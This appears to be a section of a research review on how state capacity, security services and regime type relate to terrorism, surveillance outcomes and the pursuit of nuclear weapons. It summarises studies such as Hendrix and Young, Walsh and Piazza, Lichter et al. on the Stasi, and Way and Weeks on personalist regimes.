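All these studies treat weakness as more or less one thing, but Hendrix and Young separate administrative from military weakness and find that the two have opposite effects. Their measure of administrative capacity combines two expert ratings, one of how professional and independent a country's officials are and one of how impartial its courts are and how far its people obey the law. Their measure of military capacity combines the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier. It leaves out police and intelligence services, so it covers only part of coercive capacity.

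Countries that are strong in one tend to be strong in the other, with a correlation of 0.54, but there are plenty of exceptions. Costa Rica has capable officials and no army, while Russia and Egypt have powerful armies and weak administration. The average number of attacks per country per year between 1984 and 2006 was:

| | Weaker military | Stronger military |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker administration** | 10.2 | 40.2 |
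| **Stronger administration** | 2.0 | 17.9 |

Large countries have larger armies and also more people to carry out attacks, so these averages could mislead. Hendrix and Young therefore ran regressions on about 130 countries, controlling for population, income, civil war, past attacks, the age of the regime and how democratic it was. They reported results per standard deviation, a measure of how much countries typically differ. An increase of one standard deviation in administrative capacity, roughly the step from the Philippines to France, was associated with 28 per cent fewer attacks. An increase of one standard deviation in military capacity, roughly the step from Kenya to Iran, was associated with 60 per cent more. In a separate database limited to transnational attacks, the figures were 23 per cent fewer and 53 per cent more.

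The two effects multiply, so a government that strengthened both its administration and its army by one standard deviation would have 0.72 × 1.60, or about 1.15, times as many attacks as before. The larger army would add more attacks than the better administration prevented. A researcher who scored both improvements on a single scale would conclude that capacity does little or slightly increases terrorism, which may be why earlier studies disagreed so often.

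Hendrix and Young think that military strength changes what rebels choose to do. People who cannot hope to beat an army in the field can still bomb a market. Good administration makes both kinds of attack harder. Officials who know who lives where, who owns what and who has crossed the border are more likely to find plotters in time, and a government that keeps its promises is easier to negotiate with. But welfare services might reduce the number of angry people without helping officials find plotters, and an oversized army might create grievances by consuming money that people wanted for schools. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from the regressions. This matters for preventive policing because better record-keeping will not reproduce the effect if it came from welfare services.

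The paper illustrates the mechanism by comparing two countries with powerful armies, Russia and France. Russia's administrative score fell sharply between 1991 and 1999 while its military budget grew. Its army retook the Chechen capital by 2000. Chechen fighters then increasingly attacked civilians, including at a Moscow theatre in 2002 and a school in Beslan in 2004. In 1986, France centralised terrorism cases under specialised magistrates, who could exchange information with the intelligence services. France had far fewer attacks than Russia, but it also had no separatist war on the scale of Chechnya, which could by itself explain the difference. These arrangements also did not prevent the attacks of November 2015, when gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris.

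The military result depends on how one measures military strength. When Hendrix and Young replaced their measure with a standard index of national power, which adds population, energy use and steel production, the link disappeared in one database and turned negative in the other. They argue, reasonably, that rebels care about how many soldiers a state has rather than how much steel it produces. The administrative finding is sturdier, because it also appeared, at about half the strength, when they replaced the expert ratings with the share of people working in the taxed economy.

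Hendrix and Young write that stronger constraints on the executive are, if anything, associated with fewer attacks, but every coefficient for those constraints in their table is positive. In the broader database, each step up the scale of constraints is associated with roughly 11 to 14 per cent more attacks. In the transnational database, the association is too weak to distinguish from zero. Some of the difference may come from newspapers in free countries reporting attacks that censors elsewhere conceal. Even so, the paper's results do not support the idea that checks on rulers reduce terrorism by themselves.

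The study shows that calling a state "weak" is too vague to guide policy. After 2001, American military aid went to many countries with large armies and poor administration, and its estimates imply that more weapons would have made terrorism there worse. The study does not show what weak states export, because its data mainly record where attacks happen.

### Could terrorism be causing the weakness?

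Terrorist attacks can make a state look weaker than it is. As with the V-Dem ratings, experts who see rebels killing judges may mark down a country's courts even if the courts work as well as before. Low capacity would then correlate with frequent attacks in a regression. Many measures of state failure also include civil war, in which insurgents commit terrorist acts, so some of the same events count as both failure and terrorism. Coggins argues that this double counting led earlier research to overstate the threat from failed states.

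Armies raise the same difficulty, because embattled governments hire more soldiers, as Hanson and Sigman noted.

Hendrix and Young tested for reverse causation by asking whether attacks predicted later changes in state capacity. In five of six versions of the test, past attacks had no significant effect. In the sixth, they predicted a slightly stronger military, but eight attacks in a year, more than almost any country in the database suffers, raised military capacity by only 0.007 of a standard deviation. Civil war was associated with weaker administration and, less clearly, with stronger armies. The test rules out a simple loop in which attacks lead governments to build capacity. A government that expects trouble might still recruit before the first attack, and the test would miss this because a count of past attacks does not measure fear of future ones.

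Something else that affects terrorism, such as a hostile neighbour or a divided population, may also have influenced which kind of strength each country chose. A reader of *Weapon of the Weak?*, Young's summary of the argument for a general audience, raised this problem and suggested using the Soviet collapse as a natural experiment, because it suddenly cut some countries' military funding for reasons unrelated to their own rebels. Another reader, a former bureaucrat, objected to a measure that ranked American administration above French. Young replied that the ratings were good enough to sort countries into broad groups, if not to rank them within a group.

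*Do Failed or Weak States Favor Resident Terrorist Groups' Survival?* (2024), the study of how long groups last, takes a more ambitious approach, using natural disasters in ethnically divided countries as an instrument, a source of state failure that terrorists did not cause. If groups last longer where disasters have weakened such states, the weakness is probably helping them. The method works only if disasters affect terrorist groups solely by weakening the state. That is hard to believe, because an earthquake also leaves young men homeless and angry, and a terrorist group that hands out food may recruit some of them. The result makes it more likely that weakness prolongs terrorism, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

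### Epidemics, crime and other threats

If weak states were a general source of danger, state weakness should also be linked to threats other than terrorism. Oppenheim (2014), in *When States Fall Apart*, a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, tested two such threats with the same data. He used a Canadian index covering 1980 to 2006 that separately scores a state's control of its territory, its public services and its legitimacy.

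Oppenheim found that states with little control over their territory were less likely to produce transnational terrorists than states in firm control, and that states with poor public services also produced fewer. Recruitment was highest in states with firm control but little legitimacy, which points to repression as a cause. Oppenheim suggests that lawless places are as dangerous for recruiters as they are for United Nations peacekeepers. An organisation planning an attack abroad also needs people who can read a map, speak a foreign language and pass through an airport, and a country without schools has few such people.

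He found a similar pattern for epidemics. Newly emerging viruses were less likely to come from fragile states than from more capable ones, and he found no evidence that refugees carried diseases abroad. A virus that kills quickly may run out of victims in a sparse population. Intensive farming and the hunting and slaughter of wild animals predicted where new diseases appeared much better than state fragility did.

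The result for viruses may partly reflect differences in detection, because a state without laboratories will not discover that a new virus has emerged on its territory. American doctors first recognised AIDS in 1981, after HIV had been spreading in central Africa for decades. In the year Oppenheim finished, Ebola broke out across Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and went on to kill more than 11,000 people. The outbreak did not burn out, but it did not travel far, as the few patients who reached Europe and the United States infected hardly anyone there. The people of the three weak states suffered nearly all the harm, as people in weak states usually do.

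Patrick studied five threats using global data and case studies. He and Susan Rice had ranked 141 developing countries on 20 indicators of security, government, economic policy and welfare. He compared the countries in the bottom two-fifths with the places each threat came from.

| Threat | Link with state weakness | Where the risk is greater |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Weak states offer havens and combat experience but few recruits or targets | Weak but functioning states such as Pakistan and Kenya |
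| Weapons of mass destruction | Limited, because few weak states have or seek them; North Korea and Pakistan are exceptions | States that look strong but have gaps in control |
| Crime | Clear for piracy, illegal arms imports and some drug production; no obvious link for money laundering or human trafficking | Often middle-income countries with good transport and banks |
| Energy supply | Real, and likely to grow | Better-run producers such as Venezuela, Iran and Russia |
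| Infectious disease | No consistent link | Better-connected countries with serious gaps in public health |

The ranking covers a single year, so it cannot show what happens when a state weakens. It also leaves out rich countries, so it cannot show how Germany compares with Kenya as a base for terrorists. Oppenheim's agreement with Patrick is not fully independent, because he credits an earlier article by Patrick as an inspiration. But they used different indices and methods, and George, using a third set of data, reached a similar conclusion about terrorists who cross borders.

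### States that can host an activity but not police it

Patrick argues that much of this happens because terrorists and criminals need some of the same things as legitimate businesses. A smuggler needs ports, telephones and banks to move goods to customers and launder the proceeds. In a collapsed state she may have none of these and may also have to fight off militias. The best place for her is a state where the banks work and the inspectors take bribes. The nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, for example, relied on manufacturing in Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey, which had factories but did not properly enforce export controls.

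A simple model shows how the danger could peak among middling states. Let c be a state's general capacity, from 0 to 1. Suppose that an activity has k requirements, such as steady power or skilled staff, and that each is available with probability c. Suppose also that the authorities fail to stop the activity with probability 1 − c. The chance that someone can carry it on there is then

h = cᵏ(1 − c)

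which is highest when c = k/(k + 1). An activity with one requirement does best in a state exactly in the middle, at 0.5. With four requirements the best host has a capacity of 0.8, and a state at 0.1 is about 900 times less suitable.

Real requirements are not independent, and no state has a capacity of exactly 0.8. But the model suggests another reason why the terrorism studies disagree. With one requirement, the danger rises and then falls symmetrically as capacity increases. If states were spread evenly along the scale, the best straight line through them would be flat, and a researcher who fitted one would report no relationship. The states at war in Coggins's work fit the model badly, since they are very weak and still produce terrorists. That may be because terrorism requires little, and a war supplies the weapons and the people who know how to use them.

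The term 1 − c is accurate only if capable states use their capacity. Patrick found that a government's will often mattered as much as its means, citing Pakistan's ambiguous policy towards militants after 2001, when it was officially an ally against them. A rich country may also have no rule against the activity. The police then have nothing to enforce, so the last term drops out of the formula and the most capable states become the best hosts.

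Terrorism with rifles and home-made bombs is therefore a poor guide to technologies that need extensive support. A uranium enrichment plant needs precision parts and engineers to maintain them. Training an AI model near the frontier takes many specialised chips, uninterrupted electricity on an industrial scale and people who could earn high salaries elsewhere. Somalia can offer very little of this. The evidence that failed states are bad places to run complicated operations probably applies more strongly to these technologies than to terrorism, though nobody has tested this.

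A company with enough money can bring its own infrastructure. Oil firms run complicated installations in Nigeria, Angola and Chad with imported equipment and foreign engineers. They put up with corruption and attacks on pipelines because they can't move the oil. A laboratory or a data centre can usually go somewhere easier, so its owners would need a strong reason to choose a collapsing state, such as very cheap power or the absence of a rule that binds them everywhere else.

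Using a technology may also take much less than creating it. A finished AI model consists of files that someone can copy and run on a small fraction of the hardware that trained it, and a pathogen made in a first-rate laboratory can travel in a vial. In the model's terms, k falls once the hard work is done, and the best host shifts towards weaker states. A lack of power stations and engineers gives some protection against a dangerous technology being made in a country, but much less against someone using a stolen copy there.

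## What do strong security services do to safety and to the institutions around them?

Police and intelligence services are mostly responsible for catching someone who is about to release a stolen pathogen or misuse a copied AI model. Hendrix and Young find that countries with stronger armies suffer more terrorism, but they count only soldiers and military spending, so their finding does not settle whether police and intelligence services help. Research on these services covers both the attacks they prevent and their effects on the society they watch.

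### Does repression deter terrorists?

Supporters of harsh methods argue that a government that can sweep whole districts, hold suspects without trial and interrogate them roughly will catch more plotters and deter others. Opponents reply that people who fear the police will not give them information.

Walsh and Piazza (2010), in *Why Respecting Physical Integrity Rights Reduces Terrorism*, tested the two views on physical integrity rights, which forbid officials to murder people, torture them, make them disappear, or imprison them for their politics. They used an existing index that scores each country from 0 to 2 on each of these four abuses, for a total from 0 (worst) to 8 (best). They compared these scores with two databases of attacks. One covers transnational terrorism in 142 countries from 1981 to 2003, and the other covers domestic and transnational terrorism in 153 countries from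 1998 to 2004.

Their model has the form

log(expected attacks) = a + bR + other factors

where R is the rights score in the previous year and the other factors include population, income, war and several features of democracy. Each extra point of R multiplies the expected number of attacks by eᵇ. In the longer database b is −0.116, which means 11 per cent fewer attacks for each point. In the other database b is −0.227 for domestic attacks and −0.271 for transnational ones, or 20 and 24 per cent fewer. All these estimates are statistically significant.

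Walsh and Piazza report a larger benefit for the worst abusers, with 17 to 40 per cent fewer attacks when a country moves from 0 to 1 and smaller reductions after that. But a model of this form implies the same percentage reduction at every step. The extra benefit at the bottom of the scale probably comes from how their simulation averages over uncertain estimates, so the range of 11 to 24 per cent is safer to use. The worst abusers would still avoid the most attacks, since the same percentage applies to a higher starting figure.

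Walsh and Piazza found no significant difference between countries in the middle of the scale, scoring 3 to 6, and all the others. If only half-hearted repression fails, the middle countries should suffer most. A government that tortures a few hundred people may enrage the rest, while one that terrorises everybody may leave nobody brave enough to act. The test is blunt because it groups the harshest governments with the mildest, and a few very thorough dictatorships, such as North Korea, could be exceptions without moving the average. Still, the result gives no support to the idea that an ordinary government can make itself safer through torture.

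The explanation most relevant to preventive policing is that abuse reduces the information police receive. Terrorists hide among people who know them, and those people are less likely to report them after seeing the police beat an innocent man. Finding out who is guilty takes time and money, so services under pressure tend to use force indiscriminately, which makes the problem worse. Foreign governments may also stop helping. After the CIA handed suspects over to secret prisons where interrogators tortured them, German and Italian courts issued arrest warrants for its officers, and European politicians became warier of working with American intelligence. Walsh and Piazza propose these mechanisms and illustrate them with cases, but their statistics do not test any of them separately.

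Their statistics do not firmly establish cause either. A government may start torturing people because bombs are going off. Using the previous year's rights score puts the abuse before the attacks, but a long insurgency can produce abuse one year and bombings the next even if neither causes the other. An instrument, like the natural disasters in the study of how long terrorist groups last, could help, but Walsh and Piazza tried dozens and found none that worked. *Transnational Terror and Human Rights*, an earlier article (Piazza and Walsh 2009), tested whether terrorism leads to abuse and found that repeated attacks led governments to kill and abduct more people, though not to torture or imprison more. Piazza and Walsh describe that effect as very small, so it may explain some of the relationship between abuse and terrorism, but probably not most of it.

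The rights index also doesn't cover wiretaps, cameras or informers. A government could watch everyone and still score 8, so the study is evidence against brutality but doesn't test surveillance. Walsh and Piazza also included a second index, which covers freedom of the press, assembly, movement and religion, freedoms that many scholars had suspected of helping terrorists organise. This index had no significant relationship with attacks.

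### Do democracies only appear to suffer more terrorism?

Many earlier studies found more terrorism in democracies, and one result in Walsh and Piazza's newer database looks similar. Countries that had been democratic for over 15 years recorded about twice as many attacks as other countries with the same rights score. The older database shows no such difference.

Both databases rely on news reports. If two countries each suffered 100 attacks, but newspapers reported 90 of them in one and censors let through only 45 in the other, the free country would appear twice as dangerous, which is roughly the gap in question. To check for this, Walsh and Piazza added a measure of press freedom and found no significant effect. But their measure only separates countries with a free press from all the rest, so it cannot distinguish a government that pressures editors from one that hides entire bombings.

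Unreported attacks would bias the comparison of democracies with dictatorships, but they can't easily explain why abusive governments face more attacks. Governments that torture are also more likely to censor, and if censors hide attacks in those countries, abuse does even more harm than the regressions suggest.

### Did collecting everyone's telephone records stop attacks?

The United States provides an unusually direct test of mass surveillance without violence. For years the National Security Agency (NSA) secretly collected bulk records of Americans' phone calls, including the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. Analysts could start with a suspect's number and look up the numbers linked to it. If every phone was linked to 100 others, following three links from one suspect would reach up to a million people.

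After Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined it. The board is an independent agency that is meant to ensure counterterrorism is balanced with privacy and civil liberties, as its chairman told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). Its members could read classified files, which academic researchers cannot. In January 2014 they reported finding no threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The programme had helped identify one terrorist in seven years, according to Perez (2014), and the board believed the police would have found him anyway. An extract published by Free Government Information adds that the programme had never directly contributed to discovering a previously unknown plot.

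Three board members supported the conclusions and two disagreed, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. The board had no comparison group, so it had to judge for each case what investigators would have discovered without the records. A reader who thinks that a few days' delay can lead to deaths may judge differently. The board also could not learn from the files about attacks that people had decided not to attempt, but this matters less because few plotters can have been deterred by a programme they did not know existed.

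In July 2014 the board judged another programme much more favourably. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government selects particular foreigners abroad and obtains their communications from American companies. The board considered the programme valuable and credited it with uncovering plots that investigators had not known about.

A list of everyone's calls added almost nothing to what investigators could get by starting from a suspect, as one would expect when plotters are very rare and almost every link leads to an innocent person. The comparison does not show that targeted surveillance works and mass surveillance does not, because the mass programme collected only lists of calls while the targeted one collected the actual messages. Bulk collection of messages might find more plots than bulk collection of telephone numbers, though it would intrude far more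 on privacy.

### Services designed to prevent coups

Some services gather information badly because their ruler built them for another purpose. In *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Greitens argues that a dictator faces two threats that call for opposite designs. A ruler who fears a popular uprising needs a single organisation with informants in every part of society. But the head of such an organisation would be the person best placed to carry out a coup. A ruler who fears a coup by people close to him therefore creates several services that watch one another, and recruits them from a narrow group he trusts, such as his own region or ethnic community.

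Splitting a security service makes it less likely that any one service will have all the evidence of a plot. Suppose a plot leaves three clues, each clue reaches one of three services at random, and the services share nothing. The chance that one of them holds all three clues is 3 × (1/3)³, or one in nine, whereas a single service that received the same clues would have them all. Narrow recruitment adds to the problem, because officers who don't speak a community's language or drink in its bars may never hear the clues at all.

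Greitens finds that divided and exclusive services are also more violent. Their agents have reasons to compete in brutality, and because they do not know who the real opponents are, they hurt many other people. If Walsh and Piazza are right about informants, such a service loses even more of its sources as a result. A dictatorship may therefore have thousands of secret policemen and still be very poor at preventing a specific crime.

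Her main evidence is a comparison of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under authoritarian rule. All three were anti-communist allies of the United States in the same region, so neither Cold War alignment nor geography can easily explain why their services differed. But the countries differed in many other ways, and their rulers' fears were not randomly assigned. Sino-NK's *A Roundtable Review of Dictators and their Secret Police* (2017) notes that the design of the services depends on which threat the ruler considered dominant at the start of his rule. Evidence of what a ruler feared before he built his services is useful because the services cannot have caused those fears. Inferring the fears from the services themselves would be circular.

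Democracies also divide their security services, usually to protect citizens rather than rulers. Clues get lost when this division keeps agencies that collect intelligence from talking to each other. The CIA knew by early 2000 that a future September 11 hijacker had an American visa, but the FBI did not begin looking for him until August 2001. Bostrom's suggestion that several independent bodies should approve the use of a surveillance system need not have this effect, because an outside judge can refuse a request without any loss of information inside the service.

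### Informers and trust in East Germany

The East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had the opposite design. It was a single organisation whose informers held ordinary jobs and reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers, together roughly one for every 75 residents. It preferred to discourage opposition before anyone had to be arrested. Counties with more spies per monitored person tended to have fewer political prisoners, and their officers relied more on quiet methods of repression. A state like this can improve its score for physical integrity rights by watching people more closely.

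*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studied the lasting effects of Stasi informers. These effects are hard to measure because the Stasi did not place its informers at random. A simple comparison across East Germany would have suggested that spying does no harm to trust, since people from heavily watched counties were slightly more trusting in later surveys. That may be because the Stasi had concentrated on places with a lively civic life.

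To get around this problem, Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring East German counties on either side of a district border. The national government decided almost everything centrally, and the districts, drawn in 1952, merely carried out its orders. But each Stasi district office decided for itself how to secure its territory, so two neighbouring counties could have similar economies and histories but different numbers of informers. The researchers also predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district, so that the estimate would depend on the district office's practices and not on anything peculiar to the county.

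The survey followed people after reunification and classified them by where they had lived in 1989 or 1990, even if they later moved. The average county had about 3.8 active informers per 1,000 residents, and one standard deviation was 1.4. An increase of that size had these estimated effects:

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
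| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Probability of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | 84 euros, or about 5 per cent, lower |

The effect on trust is small for any one person. The income estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent, and the result for self-employment becomes uncertain in stricter tests that allow for the small number of districts. Political interest was already lower just after the Berlin Wall fell, before most people could read their files, so the spying itself seems to have reduced it, rather than what people later read. The losses in income and employment became clear by the mid-1990s and were still visible in the late 2000s, although the effects were smaller for people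 born in 1974 or later.

Lichter and colleagues also checked whether the paired counties had differed before East Germany existed. Voter turnout, unemployment and other figures from the 1920s and 1930s show no clear relationship with later spying, though with only 102 observations the check could miss a moderate difference. Another weakness is that the method attributes everything that changed at a district border to the Stasi. Districts could not make laws, but a zealous Stasi chief may have worked beside an equally zealous party secretary. The results held when Lichter and colleagues controlled for the share of local leaders who belonged to the ruling party, so the party's influence is a less likely explanation but still a possible one.

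It is also unclear how much of the economic damage came from lost trust. Much of the income effect seems to come from people getting less education. Lichter and colleagues think that people who trust others less invest less in schooling. But the regime also barred students it suspected of disloyalty from university, and more informers meant more suspects. That punishment would lower incomes even if trust had no economic value. A surveillance system that never punished anyone might therefore do less economic damage than the Stasi did. Lichter and colleagues published the study in 2021 with the same main conclusions about trust, income and work.

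Everyone in these comparisons lived under the Stasi, so the comparisons measure the harm from adding informers in a country that already had many. They do not measure how many bombings or murders the informers prevented. The East German government collapsed in 1989 despite having one of the densest networks of informers in history.

### Facial recognition in China

Software can now do some of the watching that once took hundreds of thousands of people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinese local governments use facial recognition and whether it works. It combines nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. They also bought more high-resolution cameras and later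 hired fewer police, a larger share of them in skilled desk jobs.

Agencies buy these systems where they expect trouble, so simply counting later protests would make the technology look useless or harmful. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead. Some weather makes people more likely to gather in the street, and no police force chooses it. The idea can be written as

U = a + bW − cWA

where U is unrest, W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A is the amount of facial recognition that local security agencies have already bought. If the technology suppresses unrest, c is positive: a day that would normally bring people out brings out fewer where the police are better equipped. Beraja and colleagues found this pattern.

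The weather is close to random, but places with more facial recognition may also be richer or have better-organised police, and either could weaken the effect of good weather on unrest. Beraja and colleagues repeated the test with facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found no such weakening. This makes wealth an unlikely explanation. The test cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the cameras and desk officers that came with it, so the safest reading is that the whole upgrade made unrest rarer.

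"Unrest" here covers more than protests, which were only about a quarter of the recorded events. Another 30 per cent were demands, such as for aid or a change of policy, and the rest were threats, including threats to boycott; none were terrorist attacks. The records also come from the news, and a police force that can identify everyone at a protest can also identify whoever spoke to a reporter, which may discourage reporting. But Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed reports of local unrest, and their counts match those from another source.

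The purchases also helped the companies that supplied the systems. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products (48.6 per cent more), including some for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. The police work probably made the difference, because firms that won such contracts had not been growing faster beforehand, and contracts with other public bodies in the same places had a smaller effect. The large amount of data involved may be one reason. A 2018 contract with a city police force in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could cover at least 30 million people, about three times the population of the province's largest city.

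The finding by Beraja and colleagues bears on Caplan's fear of lasting tyranny, though they do not claim that facial recognition is the main reason for China's political stability or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. Dictators have usually depended on large numbers of people who might refuse an order or change sides, as many East German officials in effect did in 1989. A government that can replace some of these people with software has fewer people to persuade. Exporting such systems could give the same advantage to governments that could not have built them.

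### Does insecurity produce illiberal rule?

Countries with dangerous neighbours often have harsh security services and weak courts, and the danger may have come first. The political scientist Douglas Gibler argues in *The Territorial Peace* (2012) that threats to a country's territory lead to centralised rule. People who fear invasion accept a large army and rally behind their leader, opposition parties find it risky to criticise him, and he can use the army and the emergency to weaken the legislature and the courts. On this view, democracy is more likely to take hold once borders are settled, and democracies rarely fight each other partly because they have little land left to fight over.

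If Gibler is right, anyone who simply compares liberal and illiberal states will blame illiberal government for insecurity that a hostile neighbour caused. Trying to reduce repression only by rewriting a constitution would also be a mistake, because the pressure for central control would remain. Gibler compares countries and their borders over time. A ruler can't change geography or inherited frontiers as easily as a police budget, so they are a better starting point than most for identifying causes. But autocrats start territorial disputes too, sometimes because a foreign enemy is useful at home, so illiberal government can also cause the insecurity.

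South Korea and Taiwan, two of the countries in Greitens's comparison, suggest that the effect is only a tendency. Both became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s, while North Korea and China still claimed their territory, and both kept capable intelligence services and conscript armies. An external threat may make it easier for a ruler to concentrate power, but that concentration can end while the threat remains.

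### What a service can do and what it is used for

Researchers usually measure either how capable a security service is or how it uses that capability, but not both. Walsh and Piazza's index records what governments do to people, but their controls for capacity are population and involvement in wars, neither of which shows how good the police are. Hendrix and Young measured the strength of armies but not how soldiers treated civilians. No result here compares a skilled service under tight limits with an equally skilled one under none, although a government would most want that comparison before building a system to prevent grave crimes.

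Facial recognition illustrates the distinction, because the same system can find a missing child, a poisoner or the organiser of a strike. A purchasing contract shows roughly what the system can do. A contract date just after a protest is some evidence of the purpose, though Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the motive directly. Only a record of whom the police searched for, and what happened to those people, would show how the police used the system.

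Someone outside the service has to be able to read that record. In the American case, Snowden leaked the existence of the telephone programme, the oversight board read the files, and a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorise it. Congress ended the bulk collection the following month. The NSA could still search telephone records, but it had to start with a specific suspect and a judge's approval. The board had no power to order any of this, as Perez pointed out when the board reported, and it depends on the government it examines. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum.

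## Which governments seek weapons of mass destruction, and which lose control of them?

A government's own police will not stop it from building weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical arms), so it matters whether governments with few limits on their rulers are more likely to start such programmes, and whether they keep control of what they make.

For years, statistical studies suggested that the type of government made little difference to whether a country sought nuclear weapons. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, linked the pursuit of these weapons to economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great power pledged to defend the country, and weak ties to the world economy. Neither they nor Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, who compiled a separate list of programmes in 2007, found a clear effect of democracy. Liberal institutions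 might well discourage nuclear programmes in some ways and encourage them in others. A press and a parliament make a programme harder to hide, but nuclear weapons have often been popular in France, India and Pakistan, and a government that needs votes may pursue them to win support.

### Personalist regimes

Alternatively, the older studies may have made the wrong comparison. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) separate personalist regimes from other dictatorships. In a personalist regime, one leader, not a party or an army, controls appointments and the security forces. Their measure uses eight questions, such as whether people need the leader's favour to reach high office and whether he has created military forces loyal to himself. It classifies Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers, but not Nikita Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin, who later led the same parties.

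A ruler of this kind often keeps his army weak for fear of a coup, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq by restricting communication even between senior officers. That leaves him exposed to foreign attack. Nuclear weapons deter foreign armies, and the physicists who build them cannot stage a coup. Nobody at home can refuse him the money for them. North Korea kept funding its programme in the 1990s while large numbers of its people starved.

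*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft paper, covers 1946 to 2009 and counts each regime once for every year it lasted. Because historians disagree about when some nuclear weapons programmes began and whether others count as programmes, Way and Weeks used both existing lists. On an updated version of Singh and Way's list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years and all other regimes in 2.1 per cent. On Jo and Gartzke's list, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 per cent.

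Deciding what to hold constant was harder. Personalist rulers start more conflicts, so a study that held conflict constant would remove part of the effect it was trying to measure. Similarly, a study of how education affects income would miss much of the effect if it compared only people in the same occupation, because education helps people get into better occupations. To avoid this problem, Way and Weeks measured outside danger by the number of neighbouring states, which dictators do not choose.

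Counting land borders is a crude way to measure outside threats. South Korea has only one land neighbour, yet few countries have felt more threatened. This weakness matters because a hostile neighbour could cause both dictatorship and the pursuit of nuclear weapons, if Douglas Gibler is right that territorial threats produce centralised rule. But the result held when Way and Weeks replaced borders with records of long-running rivalries, so outside threats probably do not explain the whole link.

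The adjusted estimates are larger than the raw rates and much less stable. In the simplest model, personalist rule multiplied the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year by about 11 on one list and about 25 on the other. When Way and Weeks added military resources and national income and left out the smallest economies, the figures fell to 5 and 6. They attribute almost all of the drop to a lack of economic data after 2000, which excluded the last years of the Libyan and North Korean programmes from the fuller models. This sensitivity to a few missing years shows that the estimates depend heavily on a few countries. The effect survived when Way and Weeks removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time, but each test kept the other three.

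Counting years also gives more weight to slow programmes. Libya's, which failed after 34 years, counts for more in the data than France's, which succeeded in six. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated how likely a country without a programme was to start one, and found that personalist regimes were 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely to do so. However, with only 17 starts on one list and 15 on the other, four of the eight estimates miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. One of those four, an estimate of 2.49, has a standard error large enough to make it compatible with anything from no effect to nearly seven times the risk.

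Party dictatorships and military juntas did not differ significantly from democracies. The older studies found so little because they averaged personalist rulers with these much more constrained ones. The result also complicates the case for liberal institutions, because a politburo that can dismiss its chairman seems to restrain him on this question about as well as an electorate would, even though it is not a liberal institution.

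*Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas* (McDermott 2023) credits the political scientists Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan with the idea of a "personalist paradox". Personalist leaders are more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes because few people can stop them, but less likely to succeed because they have weakened the bureaucracy that a large industrial project needs. On the updated Singh and Way list, eight of the 17 countries that started programmes after 1945 ended up with the bomb. If other governments finish about half of their programmes and personalist ones start three times as many, personalist governments will still get the bomb more often unless their success rate is one in six or lower. Mao's China and North Korea finished their programmes, while Iraq and Libya did not. That success rate is well above one in six, although four cases are too few to establish a rate.

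### Too many explanations

A leader's past may matter as much as his form of government. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000. Those who had taken part in a rebellion against the state were more than six times as likely as others to pursue nuclear weapons. In a 2015 summary for Arms Control Wonk, the researchers put the figure at five times. They suggest that former rebels distrust allies, prize independence and tolerate risk. Charles de Gaulle counts as a rebel, which may help explain why France, a democracy with American protection, wanted its own bomb. Fuhrmann and Horowitz control for regime type, but rebels often become personalist dictators, and there have been so few nuclear programmes that the evidence for the two explanations comes partly from the same leaders.

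Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, rechecked the variables that earlier studies had proposed and found that few explain past programmes well and even fewer help to predict new ones. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, agree, noting that the field has more explanations than cases. They count 31 variables in the quantitative work. Even if all 31 were unrelated to nuclear weapons, testing each one once would give about an 80 per cent chance that at least one passed the usual test of significance. They prefer to explain proliferation by whether the ruling coalition depends on foreign trade, which statistical studies have left out. That is Solingen's own theory, though it fits Singh and Way's finding about weak ties to the world economy.

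The result for personalist regimes is more credible than most of the 31 results because there is a clear reason to expect it, and the histories of several programmes show that reason at work. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the result is a poor basis for predicting what any particular dictator will do.

### Democracies that built the bomb

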